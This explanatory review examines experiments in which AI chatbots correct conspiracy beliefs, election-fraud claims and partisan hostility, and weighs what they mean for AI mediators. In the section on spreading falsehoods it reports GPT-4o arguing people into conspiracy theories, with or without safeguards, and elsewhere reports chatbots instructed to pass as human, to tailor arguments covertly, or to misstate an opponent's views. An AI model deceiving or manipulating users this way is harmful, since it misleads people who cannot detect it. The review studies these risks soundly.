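If two communities both overestimate the flow of their river, somebody has to correct them, and they have to believe the correction. Researchers have tested whether people will accept this kind of correction from a chatbot that talks to one person at a time about something that person already believes.

These experiments study persuasion rather than mediation, because only one party is present. But a mediator between hostile communities will sometimes have to tell people that a belief about the dispute is false, and the experiments show how people react when an AI does this, including on subjects that bitterly divide Americans.

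### The 2024 conspiracy experiments

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier attempts at debunking had failed because they were too general. Believers in a conspiracy theory often know a great deal about it, and two people may believe the same theory for different reasons. A language model can respond to each person's own reasons. The researchers tested this on Americans as follows:

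1. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it.
2. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo summarised the theory, and the participant rated the summary from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Only people who leaned toward believing it continued.
3. The participant had a three-round conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, lasting about eight minutes. At random, they discussed either their theory, which the model had instructions to argue against, or an unrelated subject.
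4. The participant rated the summary again.

The researchers told all participants that they were talking to an AI. In the first experiment, belief fell by 21% among people who discussed their theory and by 1% among the others, a difference of 16.8 points on the 100-point scale. In the second, it fell by 19% and 3%, a difference of 12.3 points. In the first experiment, 27% of those who discussed their theory ended up below the midpoint of the scale, so most still believed it, but less firmly.

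When the researchers contacted the first experiment's participants again after ten days and after two months, belief had not significantly recovered. About 14% did not reply, but even if all of them had gone back to their original belief, the groups would still have differed by 12.7 points.

Belief in theories about fraud in the 2020 presidential election also fell, by 10.6 points more than in the comparison group. The difference was 5.8 points among people who considered their theory extremely important to their worldview. People with little trust in AI changed their minds less, but the researchers still estimated reductions of about 7 to 14 points for them. This is encouraging for a mediator, although people who distrust AI enough to refuse the conversation would not appear in the data.

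These figures come from the original article, which contained errors that the journal *Science* flagged in June 2026. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern* explains that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding mistake had added stray rows to the public dataset. The corrected data that Costello and colleagues released in September cover 2,044 people in the main analyses, down from 2,190, and still show a fall of about 20% that lasts two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan said his group had reproduced the result in two independent experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. The main finding therefore looks sound, though some detailed figures may change.

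### Republicans and the 2020 election

A claim that an election was stolen resembles a dispute between communities more than a theory about the moon landing does, because anyone who gives it up concedes a point to the other party. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, tried the method on 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. They ran two experiments before the 2024 election, comparing four kinds of conversation:

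- **Tailored to information:** GPT-4 Turbo responded to the reasons the person had given.
- **Tailored to values:** GPT-4 Turbo also received a summary of the person's values. It had instructions to fit its arguments to them without making this obvious.
- **Flat denial:** GPT-4o told the person that the claim was false, without offering evidence or reasons.
- **Unrelated:** GPT-4 Turbo debated whether cats or dogs make better companions.

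The researchers measured belief that fraud had changed the result, and also confidence in the specific claim each person had made, such as a claim about postal votes. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, in *Supplementary Materials for Dialogues on Democracy*, report these differences on 100-point scales:

| Comparison | Lower belief that fraud changed the result | Lower confidence in the person's own claim |
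|---|---|---|
| Information against flat denial (first experiment) | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| Values against flat denial (first experiment) | 2.4 (not significant) | 2.2 (not significant) |
| Information against cats and dogs (second experiment) | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| Information against flat denial (second experiment) | 1.3 (not significant) | 4.6 |

Tailoring arguments to listeners' values had no detectable benefit. The average result was slightly better with information alone, and the margin of error makes it unlikely that tailoring could have improved on it by much more than a point. A chatbot mediator that secretly adapted its arguments to a profile of the listener would look manipulative if anyone found out, and there seems to be little reason to take that risk.

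The reductions are much smaller than the 10.6 points for election fraud in 2024. Where the participants came from probably doesn't fully explain the difference, because Costello and colleagues also found a fall of 11 points across all theories when they tried their method on people from Lucid, the survey supplier that Hopkins and colleagues used. Perhaps Republicans were less willing to give up the claim with another election approaching and the same candidate running, but the experiments did not test this.

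More people also left the tailored conversations. In the chat version of the first experiment, 15% of people in the information condition dropped out, compared with 7% who got a flat denial. The people who left may have been the most annoyed. But when the researchers assumed that everyone who left had kept their original belief, the main effects of the information condition barely changed in the first experiment and shrank only slightly in the second.

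According to the paper's abstract, the firmest believers changed the most, but in the supplement's main models, the effect did not depend on how strongly people had initially believed in fraud. The conversations also did not significantly change participants' confidence that officials would count the 2024 votes fairly, so correcting a belief about the last dispute may do little to prevent the next one.

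### Feelings about opponents

People can accept a correction and still dislike the side that was right. Hopkins and colleagues found no significant change in affective polarisation, how much more warmly people feel toward their own party than toward the other.

The result may be different when the false belief is an accusation against a group. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 1,224 people who believed such theories. Belief fell, and participants who began with an unfavourable view of Jews came to see them more favourably, presumably because giving up the theory removed one of their reasons for hostility.

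#### An opponent who listens

Most political disputes involve values as well as facts, so there may be no false claim to correct. Hruschka and Appel, in *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), tested whether the chatbot's manner matters in such disputes. In January and February 2025, 1,035 Americans talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini about one of four issues, such as gun regulation or aid to Ukraine, chosen because it was the one on which they held the most extreme view. The chatbot always argued against that view. One version was blunt, while another acknowledged the person's points, hedged its own claims and ended each message with a question. A comparison group chatted pleasantly about firefighters.

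The researchers measured how extreme an opinion was by its distance from the middle of an 11-point scale:

*P* = |*x* − *m*|

Here *x* is the person's answer and *m* is the midpoint, so *P* runs from 0 to 5. Across the two experiments, *P* fell 0.27 standard deviations (roughly 0.3 points) more with the listening chatbot than with the firefighters chat. The blunt chatbot had about the same effect (0.28 standard deviations). In the first experiment alone, the groups did not differ significantly.

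The chatbot's manner made more difference to feelings. On a scale from extremely cold to extremely warm, people who had talked to the listening chatbot warmed toward human opponents by 0.23 standard deviations more than the firefighters group and 0.55 more than those who got the blunt version. Hruschka and Appel warn that a blunt chatbot could even increase hostility, so an AI that is right but blunt might persuade people and still damage relations between opponents.

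People who had talked to the listening chatbot were also more willing than those in the blunt condition to talk to a human opponent (by 0.29 standard deviations). Their messages to the chatbot became more considerate, but this did not carry over when they replied to another participant's opinion on a different topic. The researchers took all these measurements right after the conversation, so it is unknown how long the warmth lasted.

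#### A chatbot with a party

In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) gave the chatbot a political identity. In September 2025, 1,983 Democrats and Republicans discussed an issue of their choice with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which presented itself as a supporter of either their own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with them. The researchers expected polarisation to fall most when the chatbot disagreed as a supporter of the participant's own party or agreed as a supporter of the other, because an opponent who disagrees only confirms what people already think.

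They measured affective polarisation as warmth toward one's own party minus warmth toward the other, each on a scale from 0 to 100. The table compares three versions with a chatbot that belonged to the participant's party and agreed with them:

| Chatbot's role | Affective polarisation | Satisfaction (five-point scale) | Willingness to have more such discussions (five-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
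| Own party, disagrees | −3.1 | −0.80 | −0.23 |
| Other party, agrees | −5.3 | −0.28 | −0.63 |
| Other party, disagrees | −3.0 | −0.71 | −0.82 |

The agreeing opponent worked mainly by making people warmer toward the other party, while the dissenting ally worked mainly by making them cooler toward their own. Most mediators would not regard this cooling as progress. The effect of the disagreeing opponent disappeared when the researchers counted only people who had correctly identified the chatbot's position.

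Participants' own opinions did not become measurably more or less extreme, so people can feel better about opponents without agreeing with them. This is closer to mediation than the conspiracy experiments are. But the effects on affective polarisation had disappeared when 1,627 of the participants answered a second survey at least a month later. All the comparisons were also with a flattering chatbot from the participant's own party, and no group discussed something else, so it is hard to tell how much of each difference came from that chatbot making people more partisan.

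A chatbot opponent that agrees with participants also raises an ethical problem. After talking with one, participants thought the two parties were 9.6 points closer on the issue, out of 100. But the researchers had instructed the chatbot to agree, whatever the other party's supporters really thought. Partisans often exaggerate their differences, so the conversation may have given some participants a more accurate picture and others a less accurate one. Kim and colleagues mainly present the chatbot as a tool for studying contact between partisans. A mediator that used it to build trust would misrepresent one side to the other, and the trust might not last once people met their real opponents.

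### Is it the argument or the machine?

Evidence and reasons seem to account for much of the change in belief. In the second election experiment, a flat denial left people almost exactly as confident in their own claim as a debate about pets did, while a reasoned reply lowered their confidence by more than four points. *Just the facts*, an experiment with 1,297 people and eight versions of the conspiracy conversation with GPT-4, found that the drop in belief persisted under most changes to how the conversation worked.

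People might still accept those reasons only because they come from a machine, which has no party and does not gloat. To test this, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, had an AI model argue against the beliefs of 955 people who held a conspiracy belief or another poorly supported belief. They randomly described the model as either an AI tool or a human expert, and also varied whether it chatted in a human-like tone. According to PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, the conversations reduced belief whether or not people recognised the AI as AI, which suggests that the arguments mattered more than who seemed to be making them.

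This is compatible with the AI penalty in the German survey, because people can dislike having a machine run a discussion and still find its arguments convincing once they are in one. People in the experiment did not much care whether an AI tool or an unnamed human expert corrected them, but both sources appeared neutral, since neither belonged to the other side. The experiment doesn't show how people respond when they think the source is hostile, which matters for mediation.

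#### Measuring a belief and changing it

Goel and colleagues (2025) came closer to this question by asking whether an AI persuades people more if they believe it is neutral. But they measured that belief instead of manipulating it, as DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) observe in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*. People who think an AI is neutral may also differ from others in other ways, and one of those differences could be why they change their minds.

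This can mislead. Suppose 200 people talk to a chatbot, and belief in a false claim falls by 20 points among the half who generally trust institutions and by 5 points among the half who distrust them. In both groups, the drop is the same whatever people think of the chatbot.

| | Think the AI is neutral | Think the AI is biased |
|---|---|---|
| Trust institutions (fall of 20 points) | 80 people | 20 people |
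| Distrust institutions (fall of 5 points) | 20 people | 80 people |
| Average fall | 17 points | 8 points |

A chatbot could appear twice as persuasive among people who think it is neutral even if their opinion of it made no difference. A developer who spent money convincing the public of its neutrality would then gain nothing. This mistake is a realistic danger because the 2024 conspiracy experiments found larger effects among people with more trust in institutions, who may also be more likely to think a chatbot is neutral. Statistical adjustment can help, but only for differences that researchers have measured.

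The solution is to have a randomly chosen group read that the AI is biased, to change their belief. Trusting and distrustful people will be about equally common in this group and the rest, so any gap in persuasion between the two must come from what they read. DiGiuseppe and Robison ran such an experiment and found that a warning of bias weakened persuasion.

### The same method can spread falsehoods

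If well-chosen arguments can talk people out of a conspiracy theory, they may also be able to talk people into one. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a language model argued either for it or against it. A fact-checking program later rated 91% of the theories as false. In the first three experiments, belief changed by these amounts on a 100-point scale:

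| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o with instructions to be truthful | +4.6 | −11.0 |

GPT-4o raised belief in a conspiracy theory about as much as it lowered it, with or without its safeguards. With OpenAI's ordinary safeguards in place, the model still promoted the theory in 97% of conversations.

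Participants' ratings of the AI did not reveal when it was misleading them. In the first experiment, those who heard the case for the theory rated the AI's arguments as stronger and the AI as more collaborative than those who heard the case against. Their trust in AI also rose more, and both groups thought the AI about equally unbiased. The misleading AI probably rated well because people had picked theories they found partly credible, so it was agreeing with them. They saw it as more legitimate than the accurate AI, although it was much less trustworthy. A community that chose a chatbot only by asking its members whether they liked and trusted it could easily choose a misleading one.

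The results also give some grounds for optimism. Belief fell by at least 40 points for 16% of people when the AI argued against a theory, and rose by that much for only 7% when it argued in favour. After the first experiment, the researchers told the misled participants what had happened and had another chatbot rebut the false claims, which left belief about six points lower than at the start. Outside a laboratory, though, someone would have to notice the deception and persuade the victims to have another conversation.

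Instructing the model to use only accurate arguments cut the share of plainly false claims in the case for a theory from 23% with the ordinary model to 6%, and shrank the rise in belief by roughly two thirds. Belief still rose, perhaps because a careful selection of true facts can mislead. The choice of model also matters, since a newer one, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories.

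Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found a related danger in political persuasion. The most persuasive chatbots gave the most information but also the most misinformation, as Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports. A developer who trained a system only to change minds might therefore make it less accurate without intending to deceive anyone.

### Letting such a system in

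The operator's instructions matter more than the chatbot's manner to a community deciding whether to allow an AI like this. The same model, GPT-4o, argued for or against a conspiracy theory depending on a few lines of text that participants never saw. Both communities would need to read those lines and know who could change them later. Before anyone uses the system, they could also test it by asking it to argue for a harmful falsehood about each side, and repeat the test whenever the developer updates the model.

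Users cannot reliably tell when a chatbot is misleading them, so someone else has to check its claims. Costello and colleagues used another AI to check tens of thousands of claims, which a peace project could also afford to do. Rival communities might not trust that AI either, so people from each side could check a sample of the claims, much as the Israeli and Palestinian reviewers checked GPT-4's drafts.

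Every participant in the election experiments was a Republican, which made sense for studying claims that Republicans were more likely to hold. But if a mediator corrected only one community's beliefs, that community could fairly call the corrections propaganda, even if they were all true. A more acceptable arrangement would let each side nominate the other's beliefs for checking and apply the same standard of evidence to both lists. One list might still contain more errors, and the side that held those beliefs would probably distrust the mediator.

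## Telling people that the chatbot is biased against their party

In the conspiracy experiments, participants had little reason to think the chatbot was on anybody's side. A mediator in a bitter dispute is unlikely to keep that advantage for long, because anyone who dislikes the direction of the talks can accuse it of bias. DiGiuseppe and Robison, political scientists at Leiden University, tested the effect of such an accusation on 2,144 Americans between 17 December 2025 and 4 January 2026.

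### One conversation, four introductions

Participants first chose between paired statements about economics, one a common belief and the other the view of most academic economists. The common beliefs were that a government in financial difficulty should cut spending as a household would, that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing, that an immigrant who takes a job leaves one fewer for citizens, that trade deficits cost jobs, that tax cuts pay for themselves, and that buying American goods makes the country wealthier. Participants then rated, from 0 to 4, how much they agreed with the statement they had chosen. Of the 2,414 people in the initial pool, 93% held at least one of the six beliefs with at least moderate conviction.

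Each participant discussed one such belief with ChatGPT, in this case OpenAI's GPT-4.1, for three rounds. The model had instructions to win the person over to the economists' view with whatever arguments and tone would work best, but without fabricating evidence. (It also had instructions to try to pass for a human, which is odd, since the researchers had told participants that they would be talking to ChatGPT.)

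DiGiuseppe and Robison call all six beliefs misconceptions. That word is a little strong for the belief about government spending, which is about what a government *should* do and so depends partly on values. The label does not affect the comparison between groups, but people would have a fair reason to complain if a mediator treated such a view as a factual error.

The experiment varied what people saw just before the conversation. A quarter, chosen at random, saw only a waiting screen. Another quarter read a general caution that no AI system is perfectly neutral and that they should treat its answers as helpful tools, not as the final truth.

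The other two groups read that ChatGPT leaned toward the party they opposed. In the light warning, Republicans read that its training data included a lot of material from mainstream media, academic sources and progressive websites, which might bias it against conservative positions. Democrats read a similar warning about material from cable news, X and conservative websites.

The strong warning repeated this in firmer language and added information about the politics of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Republicans read that Altman had once compared Donald Trump to Adolf Hitler, donated $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden in 2024 and given money to many other Democrats. They also saw a photograph of him with Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic Speaker of the House, at a 2017 awards ceremony run by the gay rights organisation GLAAD. Democrats read that Altman had given $1 million to Trump's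 inaugural fund and had recently criticised the Democratic Party over innovation and the redistribution of wealth. They saw a photograph of him with Trump at the White House in 2025.

To avoid deceiving anyone, the researchers used only authentic pictures and true statements about Altman. The claims about training data are harder to defend, because a dataset cannot be skewed toward both sides at once, even if it contains plenty of material from each. At the end, they told participants that research on the direction of AI bias was still inconclusive.

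GPT-4.1 had the same instructions in every group. The warnings could therefore damage its perceived legitimacy while its trustworthiness stayed the same.

### How much persuasion the warnings removed

| Introduction | Average fall in agreement (0 to 4 scale) | Loss of persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 1.20 | |
| General caution | About the same as with no warning | None detected |
| Light warning | 0.93 | 23% |
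| Strong warning | 0.86 | 28% |

The last column compares each fall with the fall in the group that had no warning:

loss = (fall without warning − fall with warning) / fall without warning

For the strong warning, this is (1.20 − 0.86) / 1.20 = 0.34 / 1.20, or about 28%. For the light warning, it is 0.27 / 1.20, or 23% using the unrounded averages. The margins of error are wide, from 16% to 40% for the strong warning and from 9% to 35% for the light one.

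Complete reversals also became rarer. Without a warning, 34.4% of people went from at least moderate agreement to none at all, or switched to the economists' statement. With the strong warning, 22.1% did, a drop of more than a third.

The strong warning reduced persuasion by only 0.07 points more than the light one, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. There is therefore no clear evidence that mentioning Altman's donations and showing photographs of him added anything to the claim about training data. People responded to being told that the chatbot favoured the other side, whether or not they also learned about Altman. But no group received the information about Altman alone, so this experiment cannot show what effect it would have had by itself. An experiment on American and Chinese developers gives more direct evidence on whether it matters who made the chatbot.

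The general caution reduced persuasion by an estimated 0.03 points, and the margin of error makes a loss of more than about 0.2 unlikely. The larger loss came from warnings that named the side the chatbot supposedly favoured. The organisers of an AI-assisted dialogue could probably admit that the system is imperfect without making it much less persuasive.

Everyone talked to a chatbot that was trying to persuade them, so the study did not measure how far agreement would have fallen without a conversation about the belief. It would probably have fallen a little, because the researchers had selected people who expressed at least moderate agreement, and some of them would have given a weaker answer if asked again. If this accounts for, for example, 0.20 points of the fall in every group, then the conversation itself lowered agreement by 1.00 points without a warning and by 0.66 with the strong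 one, which is 34% less. The published figure of 28% may therefore be a slight underestimate.

### Arguing back or switching off

A warning could make a chatbot less persuasive in two ways. People might use the warning as a shortcut, decide that the chatbot is not worth listening to and stop making an effort. Or they might feel that an opponent is attacking their opinion and work harder to defend it, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. People who lose interest should write short replies, while people who are defending their opinion should offer counterarguments or dismiss the evidence.

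To see which had happened, DiGiuseppe and Robison counted the words that participants wrote and scored how argumentative and how dismissive they were. They scored each trait as follows:

1. A program paired each transcript with 15 others at random. Since other transcripts also drew it as a partner, each took part in about 30 comparisons.
2. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini read both transcripts in a pair and picked the more argumentative human, or declared a tie. Its instructions defined arguing as challenging the chatbot, disputing its claims, demanding justification or offering counterarguments.
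3. A statistical model converted the results of roughly 32,000 comparisons into a score for each participant.

The third step uses the Bradley–Terry model, which works much like the rating of chess players. If participants *i* and *j* have scores *z*ᵢ and *z*ⱼ, the chance that the judge finds *i* more argumentative is

*P*(*i* beats *j*) = e^(*z*ᵢ) / (e^(*z*ᵢ) + e^(*z*ⱼ))

Two people with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A person with a score of 1 beats a person with a score of 0 about 73% of the time, and a person with a score of 2 beats that same person about 88% of the time. The program finds the scores that best fit all the wins and losses. It can therefore rank two people whom the judge never compared, if a chain of other comparisons connects them. Because 30 comparisons leave some doubt about a person's score, the researchers drew ten plausible scores for each person,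 ran their analysis on each set and combined the results.

Asking a language model to score each transcript would be simpler than comparing pairs, but models are surprisingly bad at this. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) tested several methods on campaign advertisements, statements in congressional hearings and survey answers about immigration. When models were asked for scores from 1 to 9, their answers clustered on a few numbers. One version of Meta's Llama gave most of the advertisements either a 1 or an 8. Comparing pairs gave better measurements than these raw scores, but averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each, did better still. Pairwise comparison is therefore a sound method, but not clearly the best.

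DiGiuseppe and Michael Flynn had developed this version of the method in *Scaling Open-ended Survey Responses Using LLM-Paired Comparisons* (2026), where the models' choices were consistent with those of knowledgeable human raters. But those raters had judged answers about interest rates, and hostility in an argument with a chatbot may be harder to recognise.

People who saw the strong warning wrote more and argued more. They showed little sign of becoming more dismissive and no sign of losing interest. This fits motivated reasoning much better than it fits disengagement.

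The transcripts show that warned participants stayed in the conversation and resisted, but not whether they did so out of loyalty to a party. Someone who only wanted the truth would also have good reason to question a source more closely after hearing that it was biased, and people who found the chatbot unconvincing for some other reason would have had more to argue about. The increases in reply length and in arguments are also partly the same finding, because a longer reply has more room for arguments.

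#### Committed partisans did not resist more

DiGiuseppe and Robison found no significant difference in the warnings' effect between strong and weak partisans. If loyalty were the main cause, the effect should have been largest among committed partisans. The effect also did not vary detectably with trust in AI, self-rated knowledge of the topic, or hostility to the other party, which the researchers measured with questions such as whether respondents would drop a friend who turned out to support it.

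The warnings also worked when the belief did not fit the person's party, as with a Republican who supported rent control. Party loyalty does not easily explain why such a person would defend rent control. People may dislike being corrected by an opponent on any subject, or they may just have been careful. These comparisons divide the sample into smaller groups, so they could easily miss a moderate difference.

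The estimated loss of persuasion was larger among Democrats than among Republicans, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.40). Among people who had seen no warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their side, presumably because many had already heard complaints about "woke" AI. Both partisan warnings increased this belief among members of both parties, and the gap between the parties was then no longer significant.

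### Most of the effect survived, for people who stayed

People given the strong warning read that ChatGPT was biased against them and saw its maker's chief executive beside a politician from the other party. The conversation still moved them by 0.86 points, or 72% of the original effect, and more than a fifth of them completely reversed their opinion. Good arguments can apparently persuade people even when they are fairly suspicious of the chatbot.

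However, the warning was a single short message from researchers the participants did not know. A political campaign could repeat it for months through politicians and presenters its audience trusts. DiGiuseppe and Robison measured opinions straight after one conversation, so they cannot show whether repetition would increase the suspicion or whether regular use of the chatbot would gradually reduce it.

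Survey participants are also paid to finish, whereas other people can refuse to start. The strong warning reduced people's willingness to use ChatGPT to challenge their opinions again by 0.20 standard deviations. If it led a hypothetical fifth of people to refuse the conversation, the average fall across everyone warned would be 0.8 × 0.86, or about 0.69, which is 43% below the original 1.20. The survey's 28% does not include any such loss.

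Besides harming ChatGPT's reputation, the strong warning slightly reduced trust in AI chatbots in general (by 0.10 standard deviations) and reduced support for politicians using AI to learn about policy (by 0.24). If a mediation team's chatbot were accused of bias, switching to another company's model might therefore solve only part of the problem.

Making a chatbot less persuasive can be good or bad, depending on what it is saying. A warning that made people argue back would have been useful to the people GPT-4o misled about conspiracy theories. But accusing a chatbot of partisan bias doesn't help people tell accurate claims from false ones.

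### How AI companies became partisan

When DiGiuseppe and Robison ran their experiment, most people in the group that received no warning had no strong opinion about ChatGPT's politics. Since then, American politicians, activists and AI executives have said many things that could lead people to form one.

Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes complaints from both sides in 2025. Conservatives objected that chatbots leaned left, and President Trump turned that complaint into a purchasing rule with his order against "woke" AI. Liberals objected that technology executives were courting Trump. Brookings also gave political quizzes to seven chatbots. The mainstream ones still leaned left, and only Elon Musk's Grok had moved noticeably to the right. So courting Trump had not visibly changed most of the executives' products, although Brookings acknowledges that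 quizzes are a crude measure.

#### Attacks on Anthropic and OpenAI

In February 2026, Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model Claude because it wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology and called the company "Leftwing nut jobs" (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes him as calling it a "radical left, woke company". The dispute was about a contract and had nothing to do with how Claude answers political questions, but a Republican who heard only the insult might expect the chatbot to be biased.

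OpenAI had the opposite problem. Its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump super PAC. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. When the donations became public in early 2026, activists started a boycott called QuitGPT. Its organisers claimed that more than 17,000 people had pledged to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, though TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* notes that this is difficult to verify.

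Opinion polls show a partisan split over some AI companies but not others. In 2024, OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats. By 2026 the gap was 12 points, while Anthropic's was only one point, according to Axios's annual survey with the Harris Poll (Axios, 2026). The Anthropic figure may already be out of date, because Trump attacked the company on 27 February, late in the rating period, which ran from 13 February to 3 March according to The Harris Poll.

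Republicans think better of OpenAI than Democrats do, but in the PARETO study, conservatives liked GPT's ordinary answers less than liberals did. If OpenAI's model mediated between a Democrat and a Republican, the Democrat could object to the company and the Republican to the text. Evidence that the text was fair would do little to answer the Democrat's objection, and learning about Brockman's donations would not make the text more acceptable to the Republican.

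#### The 2026 midterm elections

AI money then became an issue in the November 2026 congressional elections. One network of super PACs, Leading the Future, wanted light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Its largest donors included the Brockmans and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The rival network, Public First, wanted stronger safeguards. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave it $1 million, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Anthropic gave millions to a non-profit associated with the network, on condition that the money did not go toward elections.

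Both networks had one arm for each party, so they were divided more over regulation than between left and right. They spent $50.7 million in the primaries. By Sledge's count, $21.3 million of that was spent on one candidate, Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York State's AI safety law. Leading the Future opposed him and Public First supported him. Bores lost to another Democrat who had also campaigned on AI safety.

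By then, the money was becoming a liability. Only 5% of the networks' direct spending went to closely contested races in the general election, and observers told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI was. In South Carolina, Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million on a losing Republican Senate candidate, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 seats over the whole cycle, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Most of the Republicans that either side supported in the closest races lost.

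In June, OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) stated that the company had given nothing to super PACs or candidates, that its president Greg Brockman's support for Leading the Future was personal, and that no outside political group spoke for the company. This apparently did not satisfy employees, and *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) credits them with getting Brockman to change course. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that he told staff he had no plans to give the group a second $25 million and called the matter a distraction.

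It is reasonable to distinguish a company from its executives, but a suspicious user may not care about the distinction. The strong warning in the experiment also relied on Altman's personal donations.

Someone writing the same warnings today would have much more material to choose from. But repeating the experiment might produce a smaller gap between warned and unwarned people, because the unwarned people would have spent a year hearing accusations elsewhere. A smaller gap would then mean that much of the damage had already happened, not that accusations no longer had an effect.

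### Accusations against a mediator

DiGiuseppe and Robison studied persuasion and did not ask whether people would accept ChatGPT as a mediator or endorse a text it had drafted. Their result applies best when a mediator has to tell a community something unwelcome, such as that a rumour is false or that the other side means what it says. It applies less to joint statements, which people can read for themselves and reject. In the Israeli and Palestinian dialogues, participants could also rely on reviewers from their own side, so a suspicion about OpenAI would not have been their only basis for judging the text.

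The same chatbot can be accused of bias in opposite directions, and this does seem to apply directly to mediation. The researchers found enough true facts about one man to suggest to Republicans that OpenAI was a Democratic company and to Democrats that it was a Republican one, and both groups became harder to persuade. Anyone who wanted to wreck a negotiation could do the same by sending each community a true story about the developer's ties to the other. A developer that tried to stay on good terms with both sides might even give them more such stories to use than one that kept out of politics.

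When both communities hear such stories, the mediator loses influence with each but at least remains balanced. If only one community hears the accusation, the mediator's influence becomes uneven. Suppose a mediator corrects one mistaken belief in each community, and both begin at 3 on the experiment's scale. With the averages that DiGiuseppe and Robison found, the warned community would end at 2.14 and the unwarned one at 1.80. The unwarned community would have moved further from its mistaken belief, and could reasonably feel that only it had listened.

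The real imbalance might be larger, because saying that a chatbot is biased against one side implies that it favours the other. Kydd's theory of mediation predicts that people will find a mediator more credible if they think it shares their interests. A rumour that ChatGPT leans left might therefore make it more credible to Democrats and less credible to Republicans. No group in the experiment read that the chatbot favoured their own party, so the predicted rise in credibility is untested.

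Researchers could easily extend the design by recruiting pairs of Democrats and Republicans, having a model draft a joint statement for each pair, and randomly warning neither person, one of them or both. They could then count how often both accept the text. Another group could read about both of Altman's donations, to Biden's campaign and to Trump's inauguration. Some people might conclude that he gives money to whoever is in power and stop suspecting the chatbot of taking sides. Others might decide that a company so eager to please politicians should not mediate at all.

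## An American or a Chinese developer: the nationality experiment

Ningzhi Liu, Yannic Hinrichs and Jonas Kunst (2026) told Americans that a chatbot came from either the United States or China, and measured how much it persuaded them. Unlike the warnings about ChatGPT, these descriptions did not accuse the chatbot of bias.

### One model under two names

The final analysis included 403 people from a sample designed to represent American adults. Each person debated for three rounds with a chatbot introduced as either the American "DiscoveryAI" or the Chinese "ZhengheAI". Both chatbots were OpenAI's GPT-4o. Participants discussed either state surveillance, which the researchers classed as a political topic, or whether social media makes people stupid, which they classed as non-political.

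Participants first gave their opinion on a six-point scale from 0 to 100 with no midpoint, so everybody had to take a side. GPT-4o then argued for the other side. Participants had to write at least ten words in each reply and could not paste text. Afterwards they gave their opinion again and rated the chatbot's objectivity.

Liu and colleagues expected the following:

1. People would move toward the chatbot's position.
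2. How far they moved would depend on the label and the topic.
3. Trust in the chatbot, and its perceived objectivity, would explain the label's effect on attitudes.
4. The label's effect on attitudes would depend on people's collective narcissism, a defensive belief in the greatness of their nation.
5. So would its effect on trust and perceived objectivity.

Only the first prediction clearly held up.

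The researchers excluded anyone who could not recall the chatbot's name and country, so a failure to notice the label cannot explain the results. But the exclusions may have left two groups that differed in more than the label. The final groups contained 222 people who saw the Chinese label and 181 who saw the American one. If each label was equally likely, chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about 4% of the time, so perhaps more people forgot the American label. Some participants may also have recalled the label without believing it.

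### Less trust beforehand, similar persuasion afterwards

Before the conversation, participants rated two kinds of trust that *Trust in AI and Its Role in the Acceptance of AI Technologies* (Choung, David and Ross, 2022) had distinguished in a survey of Americans. *Human-like trust* concerns a system's character, including its apparent benevolence and integrity and the values behind its design. *Functionality trust* concerns its competence, so a person can have it in a system built by a rival they don't trust.

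The Chinese label lowered human-like trust by 0.26 standard deviations, so about 60% of people who saw the American label would have given a higher rating than the average person who saw the Chinese one. Functionality trust was almost identical under the two labels.

Participants had less human-like trust in the Chinese chatbot, but the two versions did not differ significantly in persuasiveness (*p* = 0.30). On a scale where 100 means complete agreement with the chatbot's side, the average opinion across all groups rose from 25.4 to 35.8, so the typical participant still disagreed with the chatbot, but less strongly. Participants also found the two versions about equally objective.

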